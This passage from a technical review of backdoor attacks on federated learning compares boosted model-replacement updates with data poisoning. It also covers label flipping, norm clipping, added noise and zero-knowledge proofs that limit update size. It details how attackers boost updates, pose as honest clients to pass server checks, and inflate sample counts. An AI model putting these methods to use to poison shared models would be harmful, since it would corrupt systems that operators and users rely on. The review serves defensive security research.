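Alternating minimisation improved on this. In each pass, the attacker trains briefly towards the wrong label, multiplies that change by λ and adds it to its model. For every malicious step, it then takes ten steps of training on normal data while staying near the previous honest average, and repeats the cycle. The resulting updates passed the accuracy check in almost every round, and their distances from the honest updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates.

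The disguise slowed the attack, as the confidence in the wrong label shows:

| Round | Explicit boosting | With estimate of honest updates | Alternating minimisation | With estimate of honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

A delay of a round or two matters little to an attacker who is always present. Alternating minimisation also protected the model's overall accuracy, so the training terms that hide the attacker from the server helped hide the attack from the model's users. On the Adult Census data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, explicit boosting of one wrong answer cut accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Alternating minimisation kept accuracy at 84%, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.7. On Fashion-MNIST, it restored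 most of the lost accuracy when the attacker wanted ten errors like the sandal one at once.

### The dispute between the two groups

The groups disagree about credit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the later attack as a modification of their own, while Bhagoji and colleagues call the two attacks concurrent and independent. Each group also criticizes the other's work on technical grounds, but neither paper tests the other's method.

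Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. They give no experiment to support this, but other results mostly do. Bagdasaryan and colleagues themselves found that early backdoors fade fast. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, add that a single early attack is below full strength even when it is injected, because the honest updates dilute it. *Beyond Traditional Threats* reports that early attacks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs are less successful and don't last as long.

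Calling model replacement "ineffective" is still too strong. The formula holds in every round, but the size of the honest contribution changes. The server adds this contribution to x, which may break the backdoor. Operators also keep updating many models long after they converge, so an attacker may have plenty of late rounds to target.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds. For phones, replacement seems more realistic, because a phone with a one in ten chance of taking part even once in 1,000 rounds can't rely on an attack that requires it to take part many times.

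The second disagreement is over what to boost. Bhagoji and colleagues boost only the malicious part, and say that multiplying a whole update trained on mixed data harms the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplied the whole update by 100 and saw no harm. They can both be right because their settings differ. The Bagdasaryan attacker starts from a nearly finished model and takes small steps, so its update contains little ordinary learning to exaggerate. The Bhagoji attacker is active from the beginning, when every client still has a lot to learn, so boosting its whole update would give one client's ordinary data ten times the proper influence.

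Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in turn, say that the Bhagoji method amounts to a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples, so the model soon forgets the backdoor, and that the attacker must take part in every round. This diagnosis is questionable because, with λ = 1/α_m, explicit boosting moves the global model to the attacker's trained model plus the honest contribution, exactly as replacement does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used a factor ten times larger than Bhagoji's.

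They have a stronger case that the model forgets the attack. The main experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues can't show how long the attack lasts, because the attacker never leaves. When they enrolled 100 clients and selected ten at random for each round, the model stopped producing the wrong label in some of the rounds with only honest clients, but it was producing that label at the end of training.

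Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues independently tested explicit boosting in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020). Their attacker tried to make a digit classifier read every 4 as a 7. With ten clients in every round, boosting had a strong effect only at factors of about ten or more. When the server picked 10 or 100 of 1,000 clients per round, a single attacker had a weak effect that lasted only a few rounds after it was picked.

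That result may understate how well boosting works, because the test was hard in two respects. First, the server learning rate was 0.25, so by the formula above the attacker needed a factor of 40 or 400 to replace the model fully. It used 10 or 100, which moves the model a quarter of the way. Second, all the honest clients were training on correctly labelled 4s, which contradict the attack. In the Bagdasaryan experiments, no honest client had a picture of a green car. This choice of target probably explains much of the difference in how long the two 2018 attacks lasted, since the Bhagoji sandal also resembles thousands of sandals that honest clients hold.

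Bagdasaryan and colleagues also claim that the Bhagoji method fails to converge on large networks. They report no experiment to support this, so the question remains open.

Later researchers have been less optimistic about how long a single attack lasts. *Neurotoxin* (2022) treats it as well established that a backdoor fades quickly unless the attacker keeps taking part in training, even if the attacker is very strong and the system is undefended. In its simplified example, the backdoor depends on one parameter. In every later round, an honest update may push that parameter back, so the chance that the backdoor survives can only shrink.

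How well a backdoor survives after the attack stops varies widely across measurements. *Beyond Traditional Threats* compares two ways of splitting a trigger among several malicious clients, both using a boost factor of 100. After 120 clean rounds, the older method retained 70.72% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.95% on traffic signs, while the newer one retained 79.52% and 57.78%. The comparison is uneven, because the newer method used 14 malicious clients and the older one used 4. *SoK* (2026), a review of 19 studies of such split-trigger attacks, concludes that persistence depends on the attack schedule and finds that 12 of the 19 studies report no period without attackers.

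Both 2018 attacks are optimized for the best result in the current round. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues instead have the attacker simulate several future rounds of honest training on its own data and choose the update that still works after them. In one test, the attacker had 100 turns at random within the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, its backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a 2018-style attack. The server limited the length of every update, so the backdoor lasted longer because the attacker chose a better direction, not because it boosted more.

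## 2018 to 2020: boosted updates compared with poisoned data

Both 2018 groups also tried poisoning the training data alone, and neither did as well as with its boosted attack. When Bhagoji and colleagues gave one of ten clients 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture, the global model did not learn the wrong label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could plant a backdoor with data poisoning, but they needed 20 times as many clients as with boosting for images, and perhaps 260 times as many for text.

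Much of this gap comes from how clients train and how the server averages their updates, and some of it depends on how the two groups set up their comparisons.

### The ceiling on a data-poisoned update

A client that follows the protocol starts from the global model and takes N training steps. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples, multiplies it by the step size s and subtracts the result. Its update is therefore

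Δ_i = −s (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N).

If no gradient is longer than C, the sum can't be longer than N × C, so

‖Δ_i‖ ≤ s N C.

An attacker who controls only the data can't change s, and reaches the ceiling only if every gradient has the maximum length and points in the same direction. A boosted update has no ceiling because the attacker can multiply it by any λ after local training ends.

In the running example, suppose s = 0.05, N = 10 and C = 1, so the ceiling is 0.5. The nine honest clients each send only +0.1 because their gradients are shorter than the maximum and partly cancel. An attacker with the worst possible data sends −0.5, and the parameter changes by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.04, which slows training but doesn't reverse it. With two such attackers among the ten clients, the change is 0.1 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.02, so a data-poisoning attacker can compensate for the ceiling by controlling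 more clients.

Adding more copies of a bad example doesn't raise the limit on gradient size. Each gradient is an average over a batch, so extra copies fill more of the batch, but the average is never larger than the largest gradient from any single example in it.

The size of C is less clear. For a typical classifier, the gradient with respect to the output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the labelled answer, and its length is at most √2. When the model confidently classifies an image correctly, this length is close to √2 if the image's label is wrong and close to zero if the label is right. Late in training, a poisoned client's update may therefore be much longer than an honest client's, although the poisoned client's gradients shrink as its local copy of the model learns the wrong label.

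The gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on the input. In a linear classifier, the gradient's length is proportional to the length of the input vector, so an attacker who could enter pixel values a thousand times too large could raise C a thousandfold. A fixed pixel range or a fixed vocabulary prevents this.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Bhagoji and colleagues used Adam, a training method that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. With Adam, the step size roughly caps the change in each parameter, so large gradients do little to help the attacker.

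### Dilution

The server multiplies every update, malicious or not, by its weight α_i. A boosting attacker cancels this scaling by multiplying its update by 1/(η α_m) before sending it. A data-poisoning attacker that has reached the limit of how far poisoned data can shift its update cannot scale the update up, so it needs many clients or many rounds.

Poisoning data over many rounds helps the attacker only if honest training doesn't undo the damage between rounds. In a simple model, suppose poisoned data move the global model a distance p towards the backdoor in each round, and honest clients then remove a fraction r of all the progress so far. Progress levels off at about p/r. Suppose also that the backdoor starts working at a distance of 1, and that p = 0.02. If r = 0.01, progress levels off at about 2, so the backdoor eventually works. If r = 0.2, it levels off at about 0.1, and the backdoor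 never works, however many rounds the attack lasts. A boost of 100 raises p to 2, which takes the attacker past the threshold in a single round in either case.

The value of r depends largely on whether honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of what the attacker is targeting, which matters a lot when comparing the experiments.

An attacker has much less need to boost when the server does not average clients' updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that training on backdoor examples immediately breaks a form of distributed learning in which the server applies clients' updates directly to the model. Krum also applies one client's update without averaging it with others, so an attacker can submit an unscaled backdoored model close to the global one. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients in a round, Krum was very likely to pick the attacker's model even when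 the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

Bhagoji and colleagues got a similar result with the coordinate-wise median. With λ = 1, meaning no boosting, the model gave the wrong label with a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The client in that test trained only on the attacker's objective, so a client whose dataset contained only the mislabelled sandal might have sent much the same update.

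### Direction, settings and timing

An attacker who controls the update can also move the model in more directions. A data-poisoning attacker can only move it in directions that training on some dataset would produce. It can't subtract an estimate of the honest clients' updates, and it can't add a loss term that penalizes unusual-looking updates, because the protocol fixes the loss function.

The local training settings matter for a similar reason. The word-prediction attacker in the Bagdasaryan experiments scored only the last word of the trigger sentence and took smaller steps. A user who types the same sentence into a keyboard can't change the scoring or the step size, so part of the resulting update goes toward predicting words that the attacker doesn't care about.

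A model-poisoning attacker can also respond to each new global model. It can behave honestly until training is nearly finished, or raise λ until the backdoor works. With poisoned data, a client's updates adjust a little without the attacker doing anything. When the global model no longer fits the bad examples, the client's loss on them rises and its next update moves the model further toward fitting them, though still under the ceiling.

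These advantages are harder to measure than update size because the experiments usually changed several of them at once. Size can be tested separately by varying the boost factor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this in the word-prediction task, backdoor accuracy rose as the factor increased.

### Gaining weight with more data

A data-poisoning attacker has one way to gain influence without any more clients. In federated averaging, α_i is usually client i's share of the training examples, as in the Bhagoji experiments. If the attacker's dataset is k times as large as each of the K − 1 others, its weight is

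α_m = k / (k + K − 1).

To have a weight of one half, an attacker needs nine times as much data as each of the other clients when there are ten clients in total, and 999 times as much when there are 1,000.

Extra data can also raise the ceiling. If the protocol fixes the number of passes over the data, nine times as many examples means nine times as many steps. In the running example, the ceiling rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and the parameter could change by as much as 0.5 × (0.1 − 4.5) = −2.2, more than twice the change that the attacker in the 2017 proof wanted. Real training would probably fall well short of this, because the client's copy soon fits the bad examples and its gradients shrink. Still, a ceiling that grows with the attacker's dataset gives little protection unless the server also limits how much data one client can use.

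The 1,000 copies in the Bhagoji experiment were too few to increase the attacker's weight much. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of the ten clients held about 6,000. Adding 1,000 would raise the attacker's weight from 10% to only 11.5%, if the server counted them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a formula that gives every selected client the same weight, so a larger dataset would not increase a client's weight.

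False sample counts are hard to classify as either data poisoning or model poisoning. The server can't see the data, so it has to rely on the number that each client reports. If ten clients each hold 1,000 examples and one of them claims a million, that client's weight becomes 1,000,000/1,009,000, or about 99%. With η = 1, the new global model is then almost exactly that client's model, so the attacker has achieved model replacement with an update of ordinary length.

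A client that reports a false number of examples breaks the protocol, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, even though the update itself could be exactly what the protocol's training produced. The attacker could also make the number true by copying every example a thousand times, which changes only the data. A server can prevent both tricks by capping the count or weighting all clients equally, but it then learns less from honest clients that have a lot of data.

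### The direct comparisons

| Experiment | Boosting | Data poisoning | Correct examples at honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji, one sandal | 1 client in 10 succeeds | 1 client in 10 fails | Many similar sandals |
| Bagdasaryan, unusual cars | 1% of clients | 20% of clients for the same accuracy | None |
| Bagdasaryan, pixel pattern | Succeeds | Fails | None with the pattern |
| Bagdasaryan, Reddit sentences | 0.01% of clients for 50% accuracy | 2.5% of clients for a similar effect | Probably few |

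Bhagoji and colleagues tried data poisoning with identical copies of the sandal image, and with copies that each had a little random noise added. They call the attack "completely ineffective" and attribute this to averaging, which scales down the client's update. For comparison, they cite earlier work on centralised training in which about 50 poisoned examples were enough to produce confident errors.

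For the image and text comparisons, Bagdasaryan and colleagues averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds while varying the share of clients the attacker controlled. On CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round. A single boosting client would therefore take part about ten times in 100 rounds, while 20 data-poisoning clients would take part about 200 times in total. The attacker couldn't control fewer than one of the 100 clients, so the experiment can't rule out an advantage greater than 20 to 1.

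The difference is larger in the text result. Each round includes 100 of 83,293 users, so an attacker who controls 0.01% of all users, or about eight, would expect to take part about once in 100 rounds. An attacker who controls 2.5% would expect to take part about 250 times. One boosted update therefore had roughly the same effect as 250 poisoned ones. Scaling the update by 100 could by itself account for most of that difference. Honest training between the smaller poisoned updates may account for some of the rest.

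However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent numbers for this experiment. In the results section of one preprint version, they give the 2.5% figure, which is about 2,080 users, but in the introduction they compare 8 malicious clients with 400, which would be only 0.5% of users. In another version, they say that data poisoning needs 4,000 of 80,000 clients, or 5%. In the abstract of the paper published in 2020, they give no counts and claim only that model replacement "greatly outperforms" poisoning the training data.

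Depending on the passage, boosting reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of 50, 260 or 500. The 2.5% figure is probably the best of the three because it accompanies the plotted results, but the size of the advantage is uncertain by a factor of ten.

For the pixel pattern, data poisoning left the model labelling 10% of marked images as birds, which is chance level because a tenth of the images are birds. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments with cars and sentences show that data poisoning can work with enough clients, so their claim that such attacks "do not work" against federated learning is too strong.

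### How fair the comparisons were

The Bagdasaryan comparison favored data poisoning in two ways. The data-poisoning attackers could change their step size and number of passes, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do. And no honest client had pictures of the chosen cars, so no honest data directly contradicted the backdoor. In the simple model above, this means r was small and repeated pushes could add up. The gap might be wider for an attacker who controlled only the data, or for a more ordinary target.

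The Bhagoji comparison was less favourable to data poisoning. Its boosting client trained only on the mislabelled sandal, while its data-poisoning client trained on about 6,000 ordinary images plus the 1,000 copies of the sandal. About six in seven examples in a typical batch were therefore unrelated to the attack. An attacker who controlled the data could have replaced all 6,000 images with copies of the sandal, which would have kept the client's weight in the average at 10% and trained the model towards the wrong label at every step. Averaging would still have diluted the update tenfold, so this attack might also have failed, but the experiment didn't test it.

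The honest clients' data also worked against the attack, because it included thousands of correctly labelled sandals. The experiment is good evidence that one client can't force a single error by adding copies when honest clients have that many correct examples. It provides little evidence about what three clients could do, or about attacks on a target that honest clients rarely see.

Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the target, and present this as a departure from earlier work. It does differ from the Bagdasaryan image experiments, but less so from the Bhagoji experiments, where honest clients lacked the exact target image but had many similar ones.

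### Label flipping by many clients

Data poisoning looks more effective when the attacker controls more clients and wants to cause broader damage. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin et al., 2020) studies label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel their examples of one class as another, such as birds. The clients then train normally and send the result without boosting it.

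Tolpegin and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip labels without knowing the overall data distribution, the network's architecture or the loss function. They report "substantial drops in classification accuracy" from such attacks.

They measure the damage by overall accuracy and by recall for each class, meaning the percentage of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. Recall matters because an attack can badly damage one class while barely changing overall accuracy. If recall for just one of ten equally common classes falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only five percentage points.

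This effect may seem odd, because the wrong labels are a minority and honest clients supply the right ones. In the simplest version of federated averaging, each round is equivalent to one training step on all clients' pooled data. If a fraction f of the examples of a class carry the wrong label, a well-fitted model assigns that label a probability of about f. For images that are easy to recognise, the right label therefore still has the higher probability whenever f is below one half.

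Images that the model was unsure about are more vulnerable. Suppose there are only two classes, and a clean model would give an image its correct label with probability q. Flipping a fraction f of the labels lowers that probability to about q(1 − f), and the model gets the image wrong if the result is below one half. With f = 0.2, flipping therefore adds errors only on images where q was between 0.5 and 0.625. The damage is greatest when the model has many borderline cases or the server happens to select several malicious clients in the final rounds.

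This also helps explain why label flipping can succeed with many clients even though the single-client sandal attack failed. The malicious clients' updates all point in the same direction, so they add up in the average. The attacker also doesn't need to make the model confidently misclassify a chosen image, because it gains from every borderline example that the model starts to misclassify. The label-reversal experiments by Yin and colleagues fit the same pattern.

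Researchers disagree on whether label flipping is a targeted or an untargeted attack. Tolpegin and colleagues call theirs targeted because the attacker chooses the class. *Partner in Crime* (2024), which proposes a way to strengthen targeted label manipulation, lists the same attack under untargeted poisoning. The "boosting" in its title means making label flipping more effective, not multiplying an update.

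### Access against power

An attacker may be able to poison data without controlling any of the client's software. A phone's owner can type whatever they like into its keyboard, and a hospital employee can enter wrong diagnoses. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, notes that the attacker can also use labels that any human reviewer would reject, because the victim in federated learning cannot see the attacker's training data.

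Boosting normally requires the attacker to break into the client's software, but this isn't always difficult. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention crowd-sourced training frameworks that accept anyone who runs the learning software, even a modified version. An attacker in such a system can control the update with almost no effort, and so has little reason to use data poisoning instead.

If data poisoning needs 20 times as many clients, it takes less effort overall only when corrupting one client's data takes less than about a twentieth of the effort of compromising its software. For the Reddit task, the threshold is about 1/260, based on the 2.5% figure. These estimates assume that the effort is the same for every client, which is doubtful because one software flaw may give an attacker access to every phone that runs the same version, and one widely copied piece of text may reach many people's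 training data at once.

An attacker can also create many fake clients, called sybils. The same survey describes label-flipping attacks that use them. Sybils give a data-poisoning attacker the extra clients the attack needs, but whoever runs a fake client will often control its software too, and could boost its updates instead. Using sybils only to poison data makes more sense when the server can check that clients run the approved software or would reject an unusually long update.

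The number of extra clients matters more in a large system. In a group of ten, an attacker who needs 20% of the clients has to corrupt the data of two hospitals. If the Reddit percentages carried over to a system with ten million phones, a boosting attacker would need 1,000 phones and a data-poisoning attacker would need 250,000.

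## From 2019: limiting the size of each update

Norm clipping shortens every update longer than a limit τ, which removes the large size that boosted attacks depend on. Sun and colleagues tested it against boosted backdoor attacks in 2019 and found that it worked fairly well.

### The limit on one client's influence

Clipping adds one step to each round. Before averaging, the server computes the length of each update, ‖Δ_i‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and replaces the update with

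clip(Δ_i) = Δ_i × min(1, τ/‖Δ_i‖).

If τ = 5, the update (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). It points in the same direction but now has length 5.

Clipping limits each update to length τ, and the server multiplies each clipped update by η and by a weight of 1/K. Whatever the boost factor λ, one client can therefore contribute a change of length at most ητ/K in a round, and f compromised clients pushing in the same direction can contribute at most fητ/K.

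Suppose the server in the running example sets τ = 0.2. The nine honest updates of +0.1 pass unchanged, and the attacker's −10.9 becomes −0.2. The parameter changes by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = +0.07, compared with +0.10 if all ten clients were honest and −1.0 without clipping. If the attacker sends −1,000,000 instead, the parameter still changes by +0.07.

Clipping also shortens the updates of an attacker who only poisons data. In the earlier example, a client that trained on the worst possible data could send −0.5, which the server would also cut to −0.2. With a single parameter, controlling the update then gives an attacker no more influence than controlling the data. In a real network, a model-poisoning attacker can still choose the direction of its update more freely, but it has no advantage in size if poisoned data can produce an update of length τ or more.

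The bound ητ/K depends on equal weights. In the running example, a client that got a weight of 99% by claiming to have a million examples could still change the parameter by about −0.2 with a clipped update. A server that clips updates therefore also needs to cap the weights.

The bound also applies to each round separately. In the example, one client can contribute 0.02 per round, which adds up to 2 over 100 rounds unless honest training undoes it. Attacks designed to stay within the limit exploit this accumulation.

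### Clipping or rejecting

A server could instead discard any update longer than τ. Sun and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to clipping if the attacker knows τ. Both rules let the attacker contribute any vector of length up to τ, and clipping shortens anything longer to a vector of length τ that the attacker could have sent directly. The attacker's best attack is therefore the same under both rules.

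It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows τ, because in the private training scheme that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server sends the limit to every client. If the attacker has to guess, rejection protects the model better, because an update that is too long contributes nothing. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose the limit at random.

Clipping harms honest clients less than rejection does. A client with unusual data may send a long update. Clipping shortens that update but keeps its direction, instead of discarding it. An honest client that knows τ can avoid rejection by clipping its own update before sending it.

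### The test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Each of 3,383 writers acted as a client with about 100 digits. The server picked 30 clients per round and used η = 1. The attacker wanted a small image classifier to label the sevens of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

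To stay within the limit τ, the attacker trained on the backdoor for a while, scaled the total change down to a length of at most τ/30, and repeated both steps several times. It then multiplied the result by 30, which gave an update of length at most τ. With limits of 3, 5 and 10, the attacker had to fit its backdoor into a change of length at most 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33, respectively, before multiplying.

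In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too high. The safe range was fairly narrow, since the limit that failed was only two and a half times the length that most honest updates stayed under.

The attack's success also depended heavily on how often the attacker took part. Sun and colleagues compared compromised shares of 3.3% and 0.33% of all clients (about 112 and 11 writers), which gave an average of one attacker per round and one every ten rounds. Attacking on a fixed schedule worked only slightly better than random selection. Success declined once the compromised share fell below 1%, even without clipping. Attacks in 2018 had succeeded in a single round. The results probably differ because honest clients here had correctly labelled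 sevens and could repair the model between attacks.

At a limit of 10, the attack became less effective as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 50. A backdoor that covers more handwriting styles takes up more of the network's capacity, and honest clients have more correct examples that can undo the change.

### Adding noise

Sun and colleagues also added random noise, an idea from differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals very little about whether any particular client took part. In its basic form, adding or removing one client can change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method clips every update so that one client can shift the model only slightly, then adds enough noise to hide a shift of that size.

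The same guarantee limits poisoning. Suppose ε = 1 and a model would have a certain backdoor by accident with probability 1 in 1,000. One attacker can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. But k attackers working together can multiply the probability by up to e^(kε). With seven attackers this factor exceeds 1,000, so the upper bound on the probability is above 1 and no longer limits the attack.

Strong privacy takes a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate. Sun and colleagues added much less noise and called the method "weak" differential privacy. A limit of 5 had failed on its own, but adding the noise reduced the backdoor's success further without much harm to the main task.

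The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives 0.025 as the variance for each parameter, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of 0.158, more than six times the figure's value. Sun and colleagues offer no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and say only that some reasonable values worked.

### Why a similar test came out differently

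Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with noise on their Reddit word predictor and found it less effective. They used 1,000 clients per round, and each attacker scaled its update to fit the limit. With 50 attackers in a round, the backdoor worked well for some trigger sentences right after that round. At a limit of 15 and a noise level of 0.1, it still had 25% accuracy. Lower limits and more noise stopped the attack but also made the word predictor much less accurate.

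The share of attackers doesn't explain the difference, since 50 in 1,000 is 5% and one in 30 is 3.3%. A better explanation is the length of the change that the backdoor needs compared with the length the limit allows. If the backdoored model x is a distance ‖x − w‖ from the current model, f attackers can replace the global model in a single round only if

‖x − w‖ ≤ fητ/K.

In the 2018 measurements, the "delicious" backdoor took an update of length 53.3 after a boost of 80, so the unboosted change had length 0.67. If η = 1, 50 attackers in a round of 1,000 each need a boost of 20, which gives a rough update length of 13.3, just under the limit of 15. For the rarer word "palatable", the same calculation gives 22.4, which is over the limit. This may be why Bagdasaryan and colleagues left five of their ten sentences out of one noise test, where the updates for those sentences exceeded the limit.

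An operator could lower τ until the "delicious" update exceeds it, but honest updates also have to stay under the limit. Sun and colleagues could lower it to 3 because most honest updates were shorter than 2. In the word-prediction task, honest clients took steps ten times as large as the attacker's, so a limit tight enough to stop the backdoor probably also removed a lot of useful learning.

The honest clients' data also differed. Many EMNIST clients had sevens that contradicted the attack, but few Reddit users are likely to have written about pasta from Astoria. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the pasta backdoor after a single round, while Sun and colleagues followed theirs over many rounds, in which honest clients could undo it.

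### Common and rare targets

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tried to explain such conflicting results and concluded that much depends on how often the target appears in honest clients' data. They tested a digit classifier with 30 of 3,383 clients per round and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 40 of 100. The common targets were ordinary sevens and green cars, and the rare ones were European-style sevens and aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours.

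Without clipping, a single client that attacked common targets in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. A limit of 1 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. Clipping also stopped one-round attacks on both common and rare targets.

Limiting the size of each update did not stop a client that attacked a rare target in every round. Backdoor accuracy on the rare target reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, but stayed below 10% on common targets. Few honest clients have examples that contradict a rare backdoor, so small changes can build up. Lycklama and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely among phones, since the server would have to keep selecting compromised clients.

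Lycklama and colleagues also compared the two kinds of poisoning under the same limit on update size. As the number of compromised clients rose, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on common targets. They conclude that clipping can make control of the update "little better" than training on poisoned data. A gap of up to 40% is larger than "little better" suggests, but it is far smaller than the twentyfold or greater difference in the number of clients that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found without clipping.

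Both kinds of attack needed many clients to succeed on common targets. On digits, model poisoning had almost no success when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of a round's clients. It passed 50% backdoor accuracy at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, model poisoning needed half the clients.

Lycklama and colleagues also suggest that the server collect the lengths of all updates in each round and set τ to 1.5 times their median. Honest updates usually shrink as training goes on, so a fixed limit would give the attacker more relative influence in later rounds. Using the median kept the limit between 0.24 and 0.86 on digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and stopped the attacks on common targets without slowing training. Clients can lie about their lengths, but the median stays within the range of honest values as long as fewer than half of them do.

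### Proving the length of a hidden update

Clipping requires the server to measure each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Clipping the sum instead doesn't help. In the running example, the ten updates sum to −10. If the server limits the magnitude of the sum to 10 × 0.2 = 2, the sum becomes −2 and the parameter changes by −0.2. The attacker still determines the direction, because clipping the sum scales down every contribution by the same factor.

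The server can't clip an update it can't see, and a compromised client would ignore an instruction to clip its own. Instead, each client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update has length at most τ without revealing anything else about it. The server rejects any client without a valid proof. By the earlier argument, this limits an attacker who knows τ exactly as much as clipping would.

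The RoFL protocol by Lycklama and colleagues does this for a length limit as follows.

1. Each client trains, clips its own update and rounds every parameter to a short integer.
2. For each parameter w, the client uses its secret mask r to compute the pair g^w h^r and g^r, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. This pair is a commitment. The server can't work out w from it, and the client can't later claim a different w.
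3. The client commits to the square of each parameter in a similar way. It then proves that every parameter is in the allowed range, that every square is correct, and that the squares add up to less than τ².
4. The server checks the proofs and discards the input of any client whose proof fails.
5. The server multiplies the remaining commitments together, which gives a commitment to the sum of the updates. It obtains the sum of the masks through secure aggregation, checks it against the g^r values and removes it. What remains is g raised to the sum. Recovering an exponent is normally infeasible, but here the sum is a small enough number for the server to find.

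The range check in the third step is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrapped at 100, as in the earlier masking example, a client could send the update (10, 0). Its squared length is 100, which wraps to 0 and would pass any limit.

The proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds on a fast cloud machine and 514 seconds on a slow one. It sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without any cryptography. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds to check each client, so a round with 1,000 clients would take more than five hours on one server, although an operator can divide the work among many.

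Lycklama and colleagues also trained whole models with 48 clients. To reduce the work involved, they restricted training to a smaller random set of directions. This left fewer numbers to prove things about but made the models slightly less accurate.

| Task | Parameters | Seconds per round without proofs | With length proofs | With proofs and compression | Accuracy with proofs, before and after compression |
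|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 99%, 97% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 60%, 58% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 (extrapolated) | 208 | 85%, 82% |

A limit on each separate parameter takes less computation to enforce, because the server can check a random sample after the clients have committed to their updates. Sampling cut the client's time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9. It relies on the assumption that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters. Sampling doesn't work for a limit on the update's total length, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

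Another weakness of RoFL is that an attacker could still hold up training, even though they could no longer take over the model by boosting. If a client uses inconsistent masks, the server detects that they don't add up and has to abandon the round.

Later protocols try to remove the cheating client and finish the round. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) compare several in *Armadillo*. In EIFFeL, a protocol from 2022, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which is too much for phones. *OLYMPIA* (2023) describes ACORN as a more efficient masking scheme combined with zero-knowledge checks. One version of ACORN removes cheaters but needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients. Phones often lose their connection, so every extra exchange makes it more likely that too many clients drop out.

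Armadillo needs three exchanges. It proves length using the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The client finds four integers such that

τ² = ‖Δ_i‖² + a_1² + a_2² + a_3² + a_4².

With τ = 5, the squared length can be at most 25. A client with the update (3, 2) has a squared length of 13 and can write the remaining 12 as a sum of squares, 9 + 1 + 1 + 1. A client with the update (5, 2) has a squared length of 29, which leaves −4, and no sum of squares is negative. As in RoFL, the client must also prove that the numbers are small enough not to wrap around.

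For about 16,000 parameters, a client took roughly 15 seconds to produce the proofs on one thread of an Apple M4 processor and sent 660 kilobytes. The server needed about 15 milliseconds for each additional client, which is much less time per parameter than in RoFL, although the machines differ. Ma and colleagues estimate that their clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN's. This comparison is uncertain because nobody had implemented the version of ACORN that removes cheating clients, so they estimated its computation by counting operations.

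These proofs still require too much computation to be practical for anything but small models. The client's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 10-million-parameter word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked would take about two and a half hours per round at Armadillo's speed. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and treat large language models as out of scope. Armadillo's guarantees also depend on the server following the protocol, and its test settings allow for at most 5% compromised clients.

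A valid proof shows only that an update is within the size limit. The client doesn't have to show that it trained on any data, so an attacker can still submit any vector within that limit.

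## From 2019: attacks that keep within the size limit

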